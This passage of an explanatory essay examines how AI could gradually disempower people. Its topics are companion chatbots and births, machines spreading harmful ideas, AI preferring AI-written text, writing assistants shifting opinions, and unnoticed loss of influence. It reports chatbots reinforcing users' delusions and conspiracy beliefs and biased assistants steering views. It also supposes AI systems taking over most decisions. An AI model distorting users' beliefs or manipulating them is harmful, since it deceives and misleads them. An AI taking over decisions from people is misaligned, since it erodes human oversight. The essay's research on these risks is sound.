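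*Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that a third of the students with human partners exchanged contact details at the end, while very few continued talking to Sam. The human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, which may have helped them. Most participants were also not very lonely at the start. But if a companion comforts people without making them less lonely, they still have a reason to seek human company.

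*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 adults to ten minutes a day of either word games or the companion app Replika. After 21 days, the study found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their interactions with family and friends. But the researchers measured only the size of that impact, not whether it was good or bad, so the result is not evidence of harm.

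*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger, four-week trial that measured how much its 981 participants socialised with others. Neither the chatbot's voice nor the type of conversation made a significant difference, but everyone used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show what would have happened without one.

The most direct claim, that AI companions displace human contact, has the weakest support. Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria reported in *Psychology & Marketing* that emotionally intelligent chatbots improved students' psychological well-being but made them less inclined to socialise. Petrova (2026) explains in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* that the 167 students in the first experiment only read about a conversation with a chatbot. Some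 of the 350 students in the second watched a video and imagined the chatbot sitting beside them. These experiments show how students expect to react, but not whether anyone saw less of their friends. The researchers also collected online comments from Replika users, including one who said they hardly had time for friends any more, but such comments can't show how common this is.

All the trials lasted a month or less, which is too short to find out whether people give up looking for a partner. Kirk and colleagues found that attachment grew during their month-long trial, but trials this short could easily have missed a similar effect that built up over years.

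### Companions that fill gaps or teach skills

Some people may use an AI companion without giving up any human relationship. Research by Julian De Freitas found that AI companions can reduce loneliness about as much as human interaction does, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on the student trial, suggests that companions could be valuable to more isolated people, such as the elderly. Their use by people past childbearing age would have almost no effect on births.

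A companion could also help people meet others. Axios describes a Stanford study in which autistic adults practised conversation with Noora, a specialised chatbot, and then showed more empathy in real encounters. Noora's designers meant it as practice for talking to people, but a firm that earns money from time spent on its app has less reason to help its customers leave it.

### From fewer relationships to fewer births

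No study appears to have measured an effect of AI companions on births. The closest evidence concerns phones and the internet. Across the mostly rich countries of the OECD, the median total fertility rate, which is the average number of children a woman would have at current birth rates, fell from 1.71 in 2007 to 1.44 in 2023. A rate of about 2.1 keeps a population stable. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo (2026), in *Wide and Shallow*, attribute much of this fall to digital technology. They argue that it makes many shallow connections easy to maintain, which draws time away from the few deep ones that lead to marriage and children.

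Their model treats closeness as a stock that people build by spending time together and that fades if they stop. If *D* is a person's closeness to others and *h* is the time they put into it in a given year, then

*D*(this year) = 0.85 × *D*(last year) + *h*,

and the chance of a birth is

1 − e^(−*D*/10).

As phones get better and cheaper, other uses of time become more attractive, so people choose a lower *h*. In the model, average closeness in the United States falls from 4.06 in 2007 to 3.18 in 2024. Putting these averages into the formula gives a chance of a birth that falls from about 33% to 27%, a drop of nearly a fifth. (The researchers rescale the results to match the number of children in American households, so only the relative drop matters.)

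Another run of the model held the price of phones, relative to wages, at its 2007 level to estimate how much phones contributed. In that run, the number of children per adult aged 25 to 44 fell from 1.31 to 1.17 instead of 1.06. The difference is 43% of the actual decline.

The 43% estimate depends on a model that leaves out housing costs, childcare and contraception. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo also cite a rival model by the economist Kazuharu Yanagimoto, in which digital leisure accounts for 73% of Japan's fertility decline but only 21% of its decline in marriage.

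The researchers have more direct evidence for teenagers. Hills and mountains make it expensive to lay cables and build phone masts, so rugged counties got fast internet later for reasons that had little to do with family life. They compared 3,084 American counties and estimate that an extra 10 percentage points of 4G coverage made the fall in teenage birth rates 9.8 percentage points larger between 2003 and 2018. But many teenage pregnancies are unintended, so teenagers who meet less often may have fewer births without changing their minds about children.

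The researchers used a similar method to study marriage among women born between 1985 and 1995. They estimate that full 4G coverage between the ages of 18 and 25 lowered the share who had ever married by 34 percentage points. This looks too large. In one place they say average coverage rose 93 points between the oldest and youngest of these women, which would imply a 32-point fall in marriage, but the fall they report was about 21 points. To explain most of that fall, they use a rise in coverage of only about 50 points. One statistical test of the method also fails, although they show with simulations that it can fail even when the method is sound.

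They have no causal estimate for births to women over 19. Year-to-year changes in a county's broadband had no detectable effect on births to women aged 20 to 34. They say they would expect this if closeness fades slowly, but the result would also be expected if broadband did not matter.

Births have fallen partly because couples are having fewer children, not only because there are fewer couples. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo attribute about 70% of the American decline in children per adult to fewer people being married and 30% to married people having smaller families. In Finland, by contrast, about three-quarters of the fall in first births after 2010 occurred among people who already lived with a partner.

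### Why phones are only an indirect guide

"Digital technology" in these estimates covers games, social media, dating apps and everything else people do online, nearly all of it before AI companions were common. A companion might harm relationships more than a phone does, because it competes with a partner for affection as well as time. But it might do less harm if it mostly replaces other entertainment, since someone who talks to a chatbot for an hour instead of playing a video game takes no extra time away from their relationships.

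As a rough calculation, suppose that 10% of young adults form a bond with an AI, about the highest figure in the survey that Axios reports. Suppose also that a quarter of them (an invented figure) stay childless because of it, and that they would otherwise have had an average number of children. Births would then fall by 2.5%, compared with a fall of about 16% in births per woman in the median OECD country between 2007 and 2023. On these assumptions, AI companions would make an existing problem slightly worse, and they would need to become far more absorbing to be a major cause of population decline.

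### How long a population takes to shrink

With a total fertility rate of 1.4, each generation is 1.4 / 2.1, or about two-thirds, the size of the one before. The number of generations *n* that it takes to reach 1% of the starting population is

*n* = ln(0.01) / ln(1.4 / 2.1) ≈ 11.4.

That is about 340 years if a generation lasts 30 years. One per cent of today's world population is a little over 80 million people, roughly the population of Germany.

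| Total fertility rate | Size of each generation relative to the last | Generations to reach 1% | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.62 (United States, 2023) | 77% | 18 | 530 |
| 1.4 | 67% | 11 | 340 |
| 1.26 (1.4 reduced by a tenth) | 60% | 9 | 270 |
| 0.72 (South Korea, 2023) | 34% | 4 | 130 |

These figures assume that birth rates stay constant for centuries and that nobody migrates. The world's total fertility rate was 2.20 in 2023, so its population is not yet shrinking in this way. If AI companions lowered births by 2.5%, a population with a fertility rate of 1.4 would fall to 1% of its starting size about 20 years sooner.

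AI systems can multiply much faster than people. A person takes about two decades to reach working age, whereas a company can copy an AI worker, like the freight company's dispatcher, as soon as it has the chips and electricity to run another. Suppose there were one AI worker for every hundred people and the hardware to run them doubled every year. AI workers would outnumber people in seven years, while a population with a fertility rate of 1.4 would hardly change in that time. Thirty years of doubling would multiply the number of AI workers by about a billion, so shortages of energy and materials would almost certainly slow the growth before then.

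Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence, because a million copies that obey one owner all serve that owner's interests. But the comparison shows that AI systems could outnumber people even if births don't fall, and that higher birth rates would do little to prevent it. Low birth rates could affect substitution sooner by making workers scarce. When each generation of workers is a third smaller than the last, employers have more reason to automate, as in the competition argument.

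### What might correct the fall

AI could also raise births. Adserà (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and fertility*, describes how it might make in vitro fertilisation more successful by helping doctors adjust drug doses, assess eggs and sperm, and choose embryos. It could also reduce housework, which discourages some women from having children when they do most of it. In a survey she cites, 65 AI experts in Japan and Britain estimated that 39% of the time people spend on domestic tasks could be automated within a decade. They expected less automation of caring for people (28%) than of housework (44%), and most of the work of raising children is care.

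Adserà also expects AI to affect births through jobs and dating, with uncertain results. Insecure work tends to lower fertility, so job losses from AI could outweigh any help it gives at home. Better matching might help some people find partners. But Hudson and Moscoso Boedo cite research finding that Tinder's spread through American universities increased casual sex and had no effect on long-term relationships.

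Daniel Hess, a researcher who campaigns for higher birth rates, thinks AI will probably lower births overall. In the Institute for Family Studies' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?*, he argues that television, modern contraception and smartphones all lowered births, and that no robot can yet replace a babysitter. His examples show that new technology can reduce births, but other technologies, such as household appliances and fertility treatment, can make it easier to have and raise children.

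Governments may also intervene. On 15 July 2026, China banned companion chatbots from encouraging deep emotional dependence and prohibited virtual relationships with minors, according to The News International's *China targets AI companion chatbots as birth rates crisis deepens* (2026). China's population had fallen for four years in a row. *China cracks down on chatbot romances as birthrate crisis worsens* (Compton, 2026) also links the rules to the record-low birth rate, though the rules' reported aim is to curb dependence. If researchers can measure how much companion use falls, they may have an early chance to see whether marriages or births change as a result.

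Fertility can recover a little. It rose between 2007 and 2023 in six OECD countries, including Germany and Hungary. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo attribute the increases to policy reforms. But none of the six got back to 2.1 births per woman, and Israel was the only OECD country above that level in 2023.

### Would groups with many children fill the gap?

Even if most people stopped having children, those who kept having them would make up more and more of the population. The Amish, a Christian community in North America that avoids much modern technology, have the highest fertility of any group in the United States. Hess notes that fertility is highest among those who avoid phones completely. If resistance to AI companions ran in families, through upbringing or genes, each generation would be more resistant than the last.

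Suppose that 1% of a population has 4.2 children per woman and the rest have 1.4. The small group doubles every generation, while everyone else shrinks by a third. After about four generations the two groups are nearly equal in size, and the total population reaches its lowest point, at around 35% of its original size. It then grows, and passes its original size about 200 years after the start. On these numbers, low birth rates alone would never bring humanity close to extinction.

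The main reply is that children do not always live as their parents did. A group grows only if its fertility rate, multiplied by the share of children who stay and keep its customs, is more than 2.1. With 4.2 children per woman, more than half must stay. The Amish have kept most of their children so far, but an AI companion that adapts to each person might be harder to resist than television or a phone. Fertility has also fallen in places where it used to be high, by about 17% in low-income countries and 22% in lower-middle-income countries between 2007 and 2023.

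The model in *Wide and Shallow* gives the objection some support, because the households that most want children respond least to cheaper phones. But it holds the mix of preferences fixed, so it cannot show whether such families would eventually make up most of the population.

The population might also recover too late to restore human influence. In the example, it takes two centuries to return to its original size, but under the competition argument, companies and governments would hand over most decisions to AI within decades. The descendants of people who had avoided AI could be numerous and healthy, yet AI systems could still control their laws and the land they lived on.

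## Would human values give way to values carried by machines?

Even if a population recovered its numbers, it might not recover its values. Some change is normal, since people have always dropped some of their grandparents' beliefs, and Robin Hanson expects the values of distant descendants to look appalling by today's standards. Replacement would go further than this, and one test for it is whether an idea could keep spreading through machines even while it harmed nearly everyone who held it.

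Harmful beliefs have normally died out with their followers, and Kulveit (2026), in *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, gives a starker example than the Cathars. In 1856 Nongqawuse, a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa, prophesied that the dead would rise and drive out the British if her people destroyed their cattle and grain. They killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved. The belief died too, though the failure of the prophecy would probably have discredited it anyway. Kulveit compares it to a virus that kills its hosts before they can infect others. A virus that lives mainly in another species doesn't depend on the people it kills. He argues that AI systems could play the role of that other species, keeping ideas alive even if those ideas harm the people who hold them.

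Some arithmetic shows what machines would add. Suppose believers each convert one person every two years, on average, but survive for only one year. The belief dies out. Now suppose AI systems convert another 1,000 people a year, however many believers there are. The number of believers, *N*, settles where conversions equal deaths:

1,000 + 0.5*N* = *N*, so *N* = 2,000.

The belief then survives indefinitely and kills 2,000 people a year. In a country with 500,000 births a year, this would be a disaster for some families but no threat to the population. Machines would have to convert 250,000 people a year before deaths from the belief matched births. (All these numbers are invented.)

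One reader objected that the same argument would predict ideas evolving to destroy the Xhosa, since most of the world's ideas don't need Xhosa believers. That hasn't happened, and the Xhosa now number more than nine million. Another reader replied that such ideas would be indifferent to the Xhosa rather than hostile. Machine carriers would therefore remove a limit on harmful ideas without giving those ideas an advantage. Kulveit thinks a culture that spread mainly between AI systems could promote ideas leading to human extinction, but he doesn't consider direct self-destruction the most likely danger. He finds it more plausible that ideas would persuade people to spend their resources on having AI spread them further, so that the harm would help the ideas grow.

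### When AI writes, recommends and reads

Researchers who study cultural evolution divide the spread of ideas into three steps, which Kulveit illustrates with Black Forest cake. Bakers change the recipe (variation), other people learn the new versions (transmission), and some versions catch on because they taste better or look good in photographs (selection). Human memory and survival limit every step, so a recipe that was a million words long or killed the cook would not spread.

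Brinkmann and colleagues extended this analysis to AI in *Machine Culture* (2023). As *Technohybridism* (2026) summarises their argument, machines can now generate, transmit and select ideas. An AI that writes can produce new variants before a person thinks of them. A recommender AI changes who learns from whom, which *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes as reshaping the social networks that carry culture. An AI that reads can choose between texts for its owner, so a text can succeed without any person liking it. Reading matters most for the test, because printing presses also copied ideas, but people still wrote and read the texts.

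A harmless example from 2024 involved all three steps. Google's AI advised people to add glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese on, an idea that came from an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. A journalist tried it and wrote about it, and AI systems soon cited the article when recommending an eighth of a cup of glue. The loop still depended on people to write the joke and the article.

### Which texts AI readers choose

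Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether language models favour things that a language model has described. They collected human descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write alternatives. The same five models then chose between the human and AI versions, seeing each pair in both orders. Human judges also chose, without knowing who had written what. The AI versions they saw came only from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

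| Item | GPT-4's text, chosen by models | GPT-4's text, chosen by people | GPT-3.5's text, chosen by models | GPT-3.5's text, chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The gap between models and people is very large for products, moderate for papers, and small or absent for films. The human figures are rough because only 13 people took part, six for each type of item. People also liked GPT-4's texts about papers and films more often than the human-written ones, so the models may have been responding partly to quality.

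Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, questioned whether the models had recognised AI authorship, since the texts were unlabelled. This affects whether the result should be called discrimination, but it matters less for the effect on culture, because a style that AI readers favour will spread whether or not they can identify its source. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al.*, pointed out that experts typically write product descriptions and abstracts, so the models had not simply rejected amateur writing.

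In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) rebuilt the results from 21,828 valid choices to test whether each model favoured its own writing. The extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The design would almost certainly have detected a preference of five points. Żatuchin, who runs a company that measures how AI describes brands, concludes that the models share a taste for AI text. But Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) quotes a study of job applications in which models showed a bias of 68% to 88% towards CVs they had written themselves.

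AI models would narrow culture more if they all favoured the same style than if each favoured its own, because variety might survive if writers had several styles to aim for. None of the five models came out after 2024, so the effect sizes may have changed. But Żatuchin cites later work on web content in which Gemini, GPT and Claude shared about 80% of their preferences.

### How AI help moves opinions

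People can pick up opinions from an AI they use only to write faster. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments in which people wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some received autocomplete suggestions from an AI that the researchers had deliberately biased. Their views were then almost half a point closer to the AI's side, on a five-point scale, than the views of those who got no suggestions. The effect appeared even among people who accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions found them "reasonable and balanced".

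*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports a study of 2,582 people, who were surveyed on their views after the writing task. The shift in attitudes covered nearly an eighth of the scale, which is a lot for one short essay. Because the survey followed the task, the result is little evidence of whether people still held those views a month later.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) may explain why the suggestions affected people who rejected them. In its 1,291 writing sessions with an opinionated assistant, writers moved from recalling their own ideas to judging and developing the AI's, so even those who rejected a suggestion had spent time thinking about it. People also defer to AI on simpler matters. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more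 happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their minds in 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed.

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a chatbot persuades people less when they think it is politically biased. In the autocomplete experiments, however, a general warning that AI can make mistakes did not protect people from the AI's influence. People may need to suspect a particular bias before they resist it.

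Companies' models can shift opinions without anyone intending it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that when Google's Gemma 3 "improved" people's posts on disputed topics, the new versions were more favourable than the originals towards every topic except atheism. But the direction of the shift could depend on context. On abortion, it weakened and then reversed as the text before the request became more conservative. The model seems to have been adapting to the user's apparent views more than expressing values of its own.

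Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, studied how readers judge people who write with AI. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote a paragraph on each of three political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a second version of each paragraph, which the writers could edit until it matched their opinion. They made changes only 23% of the time and preferred the AI version in 63% of cases. Another 10,017 people read the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. On a 100-point scale, they rated writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident when AI had helped.

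These effects are modest, and they concern how writers come across, not what they believe. They could still matter if millions of people use the same tools, because readers would see the public as more extreme and more certain than it is.

### Words change faster than subjects

Written text is poor evidence that people themselves have changed, because a chatbot may have written it. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) therefore examined unscripted speech, using about 22 million words from science and technology podcasts recorded before and after 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. Words that chatbots overuse became about 23% more common on average, while their synonyms rose by 3%, which was not statistically significant.

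Individual words varied a lot around the average. Of the 20 words, 14 became more common and six, including "crucial" and "realm", became less common. "Delve", the most famous example, rose from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, which could be chance. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether chatbots caused the overall change. They also chose speakers who were especially likely to have encountered AI text. Because they pooled the years from 2023 to 2025, their figures can't show whether the new habits are growing or fading.

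The evidence is firmer that AI help makes people seem more alike. Readers in the study by Röttger and colleagues gave AI-assisted paragraphs more similar ratings on 22 of 29 measures. The spread in ratings of writers' confidence, for example, shrank by about 15%. Much of this happened because AI helped the weakest writing most. Confidence ratings rose by about 18 points for writers who had seemed unconfident, but by fewer than three for those who already seemed confident. Some of the lost variety may therefore have been weak writing that the writers were glad to improve.

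The topics people write about seem to have changed less. *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (2025) compares essays from an online course before and after ChatGPT's release. Terms related to chatbots became more common, but the broader topics did not change meaningfully. A society could therefore adopt a chatbot's vocabulary and still argue about the same things.

### Customers, training data and published values

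Films, books and chatbots still need paying customers, so companies that produced a culture people hated should lose money. This is a real check while people have money and choose for themselves. But AI agents may soon do much of the choosing, and their tastes can win even in a market where most buyers are human. In the product experiment, people picked the item with GPT-4's description 36% of the time, and models picked it 89% of the time. If models make a fraction *x* of all purchases, that item's share of sales is

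0.36(1 − *x*) + 0.89*x*,

which passes one half when *x* is about 0.26. Sellers would then do better to write for machines, although people still made nearly three-quarters of the purchases and mostly preferred the human description. The exact threshold depends on the tastes of six judges, and customers could tell their agents to ignore style, provided they knew about the problem.

Customers may also choose things they object to in principle. Most writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues did not want AI to make them sound more extreme, but warning them that it tends to do so had no reliable effect on how often they edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own.

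Another reply is that AI learns from human writing, so any values it spreads are human ones. The values do come from humans, but human writing contains nearly every value anyone has recorded, and even the Xhosa prophecy, so something has to determine which values a model favours. Anderson and colleagues suggest that chatbots may use certain words so often because of a stage of training in which people rate answers. The words would then reflect the raters' taste, which users may not share. AI text also ends up in later training data. The researcher Yakura, who has studied chatbot vocabulary in scripted talks, warned in Communications of the ACM that each round of this loop could leave language less diverse.

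Companies also publish the values they train for. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The first is the foundation, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. Publication lets outsiders compare a model's behaviour with the company's promises and complain when they differ. OpenAI also retired much of its detailed style guidance, which leaves more for the models to decide. It reasoned that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

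A company's published values are evidence of what it wants, but they don't show what its model has learned. Röttger and colleagues explicitly told models to preserve each writer's position, and this did not significantly reduce the exaggeration. Training a separate model to pick less distorted drafts worked better, but people liked the results less. A company that wanted to be faithful to its users might therefore have to sell them a product they like less.

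If the training did work, a few companies would be choosing values for hundreds of millions of people, which would concentrate power rather than replace humans. But Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT, which come from rival companies in two countries, nearly always distorted writers' images in the same direction. For instance, they made writers seem richer and better educated. The three companies are unlikely to have each chosen this, so it seems closer to the drift that Kulveit and colleagues fear than to rule by a few executives.

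### Does the process start with culture?

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that gradual disempowerment would begin with culture. AI would take over producing culture, then decide what reaches people, and finally replace the friends and advisers who help them work out what they believe. Damaged values would lead to bad politics and so to weak regulation, which would speed up AI adoption and damage values further.

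This sequence is circular, so it gives no reason to start with culture. AI has to be in use before it can affect anyone's values, and companies mostly adopt it to save money or win customers, so the economy is at least as plausible a starting point. Sahoo offers no new data. The main precedent is social media, which Sahoo blames for radicalising politics and changing election results, but the works cited to support this were published in 2014, too early to document most of what happened.

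It is easier to defend the more modest claim that culture could be decisive even if the trouble began elsewhere. People who want the wrong things can't protect themselves with votes or money. Kulveit points out that the Xhosa, whose mass killing of their own cattle in 1856–57 led to famine, would have voted to do it.

Sahoo also argues that cultural loss is hard to notice because people judge their culture by values they got from it. The autocomplete experiments partly support this, since most participants thought a biased assistant was balanced. But the researchers easily detected the bias by comparing these participants with people who had no assistant. Such comparisons get harder as fewer people live without AI.

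The same difficulty affects Sahoo's proposed index of human influence over culture. One of its four parts divides the diversity of AI-made culture by that of human culture, both measured as entropy, and caps the result at 1. If people use eight equally common styles and AI uses four, their entropies are 3 bits and 2 bits, so the score is 2/3. If people then copy the AI until they too use only four, the score rises to 1, even though the number of human styles has halved. Sahoo acknowledges that the baseline would need recalibrating if human culture narrowed. A fixed baseline from before 2022 would avoid the problem, but it would also count ordinary changes in fashion as losses.

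### Telling influence from replacement

One way to tell whether machines have influenced human culture or replaced people as its carriers is to take the machines away. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment that did this with 30 small populations, each with five generations of eight players. Half of the populations had three machines in the first generation. Strategies that people seldom found for themselves but could easily learn stayed in use after the machines were gone. This was influence rather than replacement, because people now carried the strategies and could teach them to others.

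The closest real example of an idea that lives on machines is a wave of chatbot personas in 2025. Some users became devoted to characters that OpenAI's GPT-4o had adopted, and helped spread them online. *Persona Parasitology* treats these characters as parasites and argues that the way they spread between users determines how much harm they can do. Readers disputed the comparison, arguing that training shapes a model's behaviour directly, without the copying and small errors that evolution needs. One person who had tracked cases later found only about half still active, and several readers linked the decline to OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o. If they are right, the personas depended on a product that one company could withdraw.

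If values carried by machines were replacing human ones, an idea would go on gaining followers even as those followers grew poorer, had fewer children or kept trying to leave. Its growth would depend on text that machines wrote and other machines selected. Withdrawing one model would not stop it, because others would have learned it too. Researchers could look for this by following the same people for years, recording what they believe and how well they live, and checking whether those who stop using AI drift back towards their old views. If they do, AI was sustaining the new ones. If they don't, and the new views are good for them, their values have changed much as human values always have.

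## Would people notice a gradual loss of influence?

A long study could show whether machines were sustaining people's new values, but most people will have no such study to consult. They might not object to a loss of influence because they don't notice it, because they notice it and like it, or because they suspect it but have no agreed measure of how far it has gone. A warning could help people who haven't noticed the change, but it would do little for those who like it.

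### Shifting baselines

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly pointed out that each generation of his colleagues took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal. He called this the shifting baseline syndrome. A sea could lose most of its fish over a century while each generation recorded only a modest decline. A survey of 108 fishers in Mexico's Gulf of California, published in 2005, found the same pattern, with the oldest fishers naming about five times as many depleted species as the youngest.

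In 1869 the physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that healthy frogs tried to get out of water as it warmed, and that only frogs whose brains he had removed stayed put. His finding contradicts the popular image of gradual, unnoticed loss, in which a frog stays in slowly heated water until it boils.

People can stop remarking on a gradual change that still affects them. In 2019 Frances Moore and colleagues studied more than two billion American social media posts to see which temperatures people mentioned. Unusual temperatures drew comment at first, but much less once they had recurred for a few years. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced between two and eight years earlier. Yet their posts still became gloomier in bad weather, so they had not adapted to it.

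A baseline like this hides slow changes much better than fast ones. Suppose people compare the present with five years ago, and the share of important decisions that humans make falls by one percentage point a year. After 40 years it has fallen by 40 points, but nobody has perceived a drop of more than five. But in the freight example, companies that delegate everything to AI grow from 27% of the market to 50% in the five years before the midpoint. People would probably notice that if somebody published the figures.

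People's standards can shift, as well as their memories. In experiments that David Levari and colleagues published in 2018, people picked out blue dots from a series of blue and purple ones. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call some of the purple ones blue, even when the researchers had warned them and paid them to be consistent. Similarly, if people rarely make decisions for themselves, they may start to count signing off on an AI's recommendation as making one.

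The way information is presented also affects how much change people perceive. In 2025 Grace Liu, Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed some people a gradual measure of climate, such as a town's average winter temperature, and showed others either-or data, such as whether the lake had frozen each winter. Both sets of data reflected the same trend, but people who saw the either-or data judged the impact of climate change to be larger (*d* = 0.40, a small to medium effect, across experiments with 799 people). They tended to see a sudden break where the change had been gradual.

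For AI, a gradual measure might be the percentage of a power company's work that software does. A yes-or-no measure would be whether the staff could have run the grid without the software in a given winter. If the yearly answer changed from yes to no, that would be harder to overlook than a rise in the percentage from 71% to 74%.

The climate evidence applies only partly to AI. Someone decides to adopt each new AI system, whereas nobody chooses the weather. Workers who lose their jobs to AI usually know it, and AI is spreading faster than the climate is warming. But weather stations have kept records for well over a century, and nobody has a comparable record of human influence. Such records matter because people mostly know about climate change from scientists, not from their own memories of past winters, and shifting baselines do less damage when a trusted institution keeps the old figures.

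### What users of a chatbot approve of

The best evidence on whether people like losing control comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the full paper behind Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations. The paper examines consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It considers people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions do not express those values.

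The paper gives the example of a woman deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might lead her to believe the forest is only scrubland. It might press her to rank jobs above wildlife even though she doesn't value them more. Or it might draft a public comment for her that misstates her position.

Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what somebody truly values, so they mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, "severe" included confirming a user's delusions, and for value judgements it meant the user systematically left moral questions to the AI. The researchers also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually happened, such as regret. They studied user ratings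 in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations in which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down.

| What the AI might distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened | Approval where potential was moderate or severe | Approval where it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | 0.01–0.076% | None found | Above average | Well below average |
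| Actions | 0.01–0.076% | 0.018% | Above average | Well below average |

These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis.

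Users usually took an active part. They asked the AI whether they were in the wrong, whether a partner was manipulating them and exactly what to write, and they rarely argued with the answers. Some sent the AI's messages word for word and came back for more. In the most worrying cases, the AI's replies reinforced users' belief that ordinary events proved a conspiracy against them, and the users then built larger theories on those replies.

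The last column of the table is the most relevant to whether people would notice. People whose beliefs the AI had distorted still approved of it, as one would expect if they did not know. People who had acted on its advice and regretted it were much less happy with it. Many of them had sent an AI-written message to a partner or relative and realized their mistake from the reaction. One typical remark was "it wasn't me". A false belief may go much longer without being tested this way.

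Approval also matters because companies train models partly on what users like. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training, on 360 invented prompts designed to get an AI to take over a user's judgement. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers did not much change how often replies were disempowering, so this kind of training would not obviously worsen the problem, but it would not remove it either.

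The trend is harder to interpret. In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. It rose sharply around June 2025 but stayed below 10%. A shift towards personal subjects can't explain all of the increase, because the rates also rose within those subjects. The increase roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but people may also have become more willing to confide in an AI, or different users may have started leaving ratings.

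The study has other limits. It covers one company's chatbot, and two of the four researchers work for that company. The other two helped write the original paper on gradual disempowerment. The AI rater came within one level of human raters over 95% of the time, a loose standard on a four-level scale. Because the researchers looked at each conversation in isolation, they missed anyone who later regretted a decision but never mentioned it.

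Its definition also leaves out much of what gradual replacement involves. Losing a skill does not count unless people need that skill to see the world accurately, judge it or act on their values. Forgetting how to navigate by the stars is harmless to somebody with satellite navigation. By the same reasoning, engineers who forget how to run the grid might score zero, even though their company can no longer take back control. The study shows that some people approve of handing over personal judgements, but it is much weaker evidence of whether a society would approve of handing over its institutions.

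### Getting richer with a smaller share

Prosperity could also keep a whole population from noticing its loss of influence. As Wiblin points out, people with a small share of a much larger economy could still be richer than they are today. They would see their income every month, but their share of the economy would appear only in national statistics, if anywhere.

People care about relative position, but they mostly compare themselves with neighbours, colleagues and relatives. If AI systems took a growing share of wealth from everybody at once, nobody would feel left behind, because no neighbour would pull ahead. Prices might reveal the change. Machines can make more cars but not more coastline, so if people could afford better cars every year but never a house by the sea, they would have a clue that others were outbidding them.

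Politics could seem to improve as well. Duvenaud expects politicians to pass on more and more of what their AI advisers tell them, and he thinks voters will feel better represented for a while. Voters who judge a government by its results would have no reason to complain unless they also cared who was making the decisions.

### What the proposed indicators would miss

People who are uneasy about losing influence to AI still need to know how much they have lost. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, find that no widely accepted measure exists. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several possible measures, including AI's share of income, the number of decisions that AI makes without people, and the complexity of laws, but each could mislead.

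| Indicator | What it could miss |
|---|---|
| AI's share of income | Official statistics credit the income to human owners, even if those owners no longer direct anything |
| Decisions made without people | A trivial decision counts as much as a vital one, and a careless approval counts as human |
| Complexity of laws | Laws were growing more complex before AI, and an AI could draft simple laws that no citizen had influenced |

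Suppose an AI at a bank answers 999,990 routine queries while people make ten decisions about the bank's future. By count, AI makes 99.999% of the decisions, but people still run the bank. Now suppose an employee approves 2,000 AI loan decisions in an eight-hour day, or about one every 14 seconds. The bank's records would list every decision as made by a human, although she may have made none of them.

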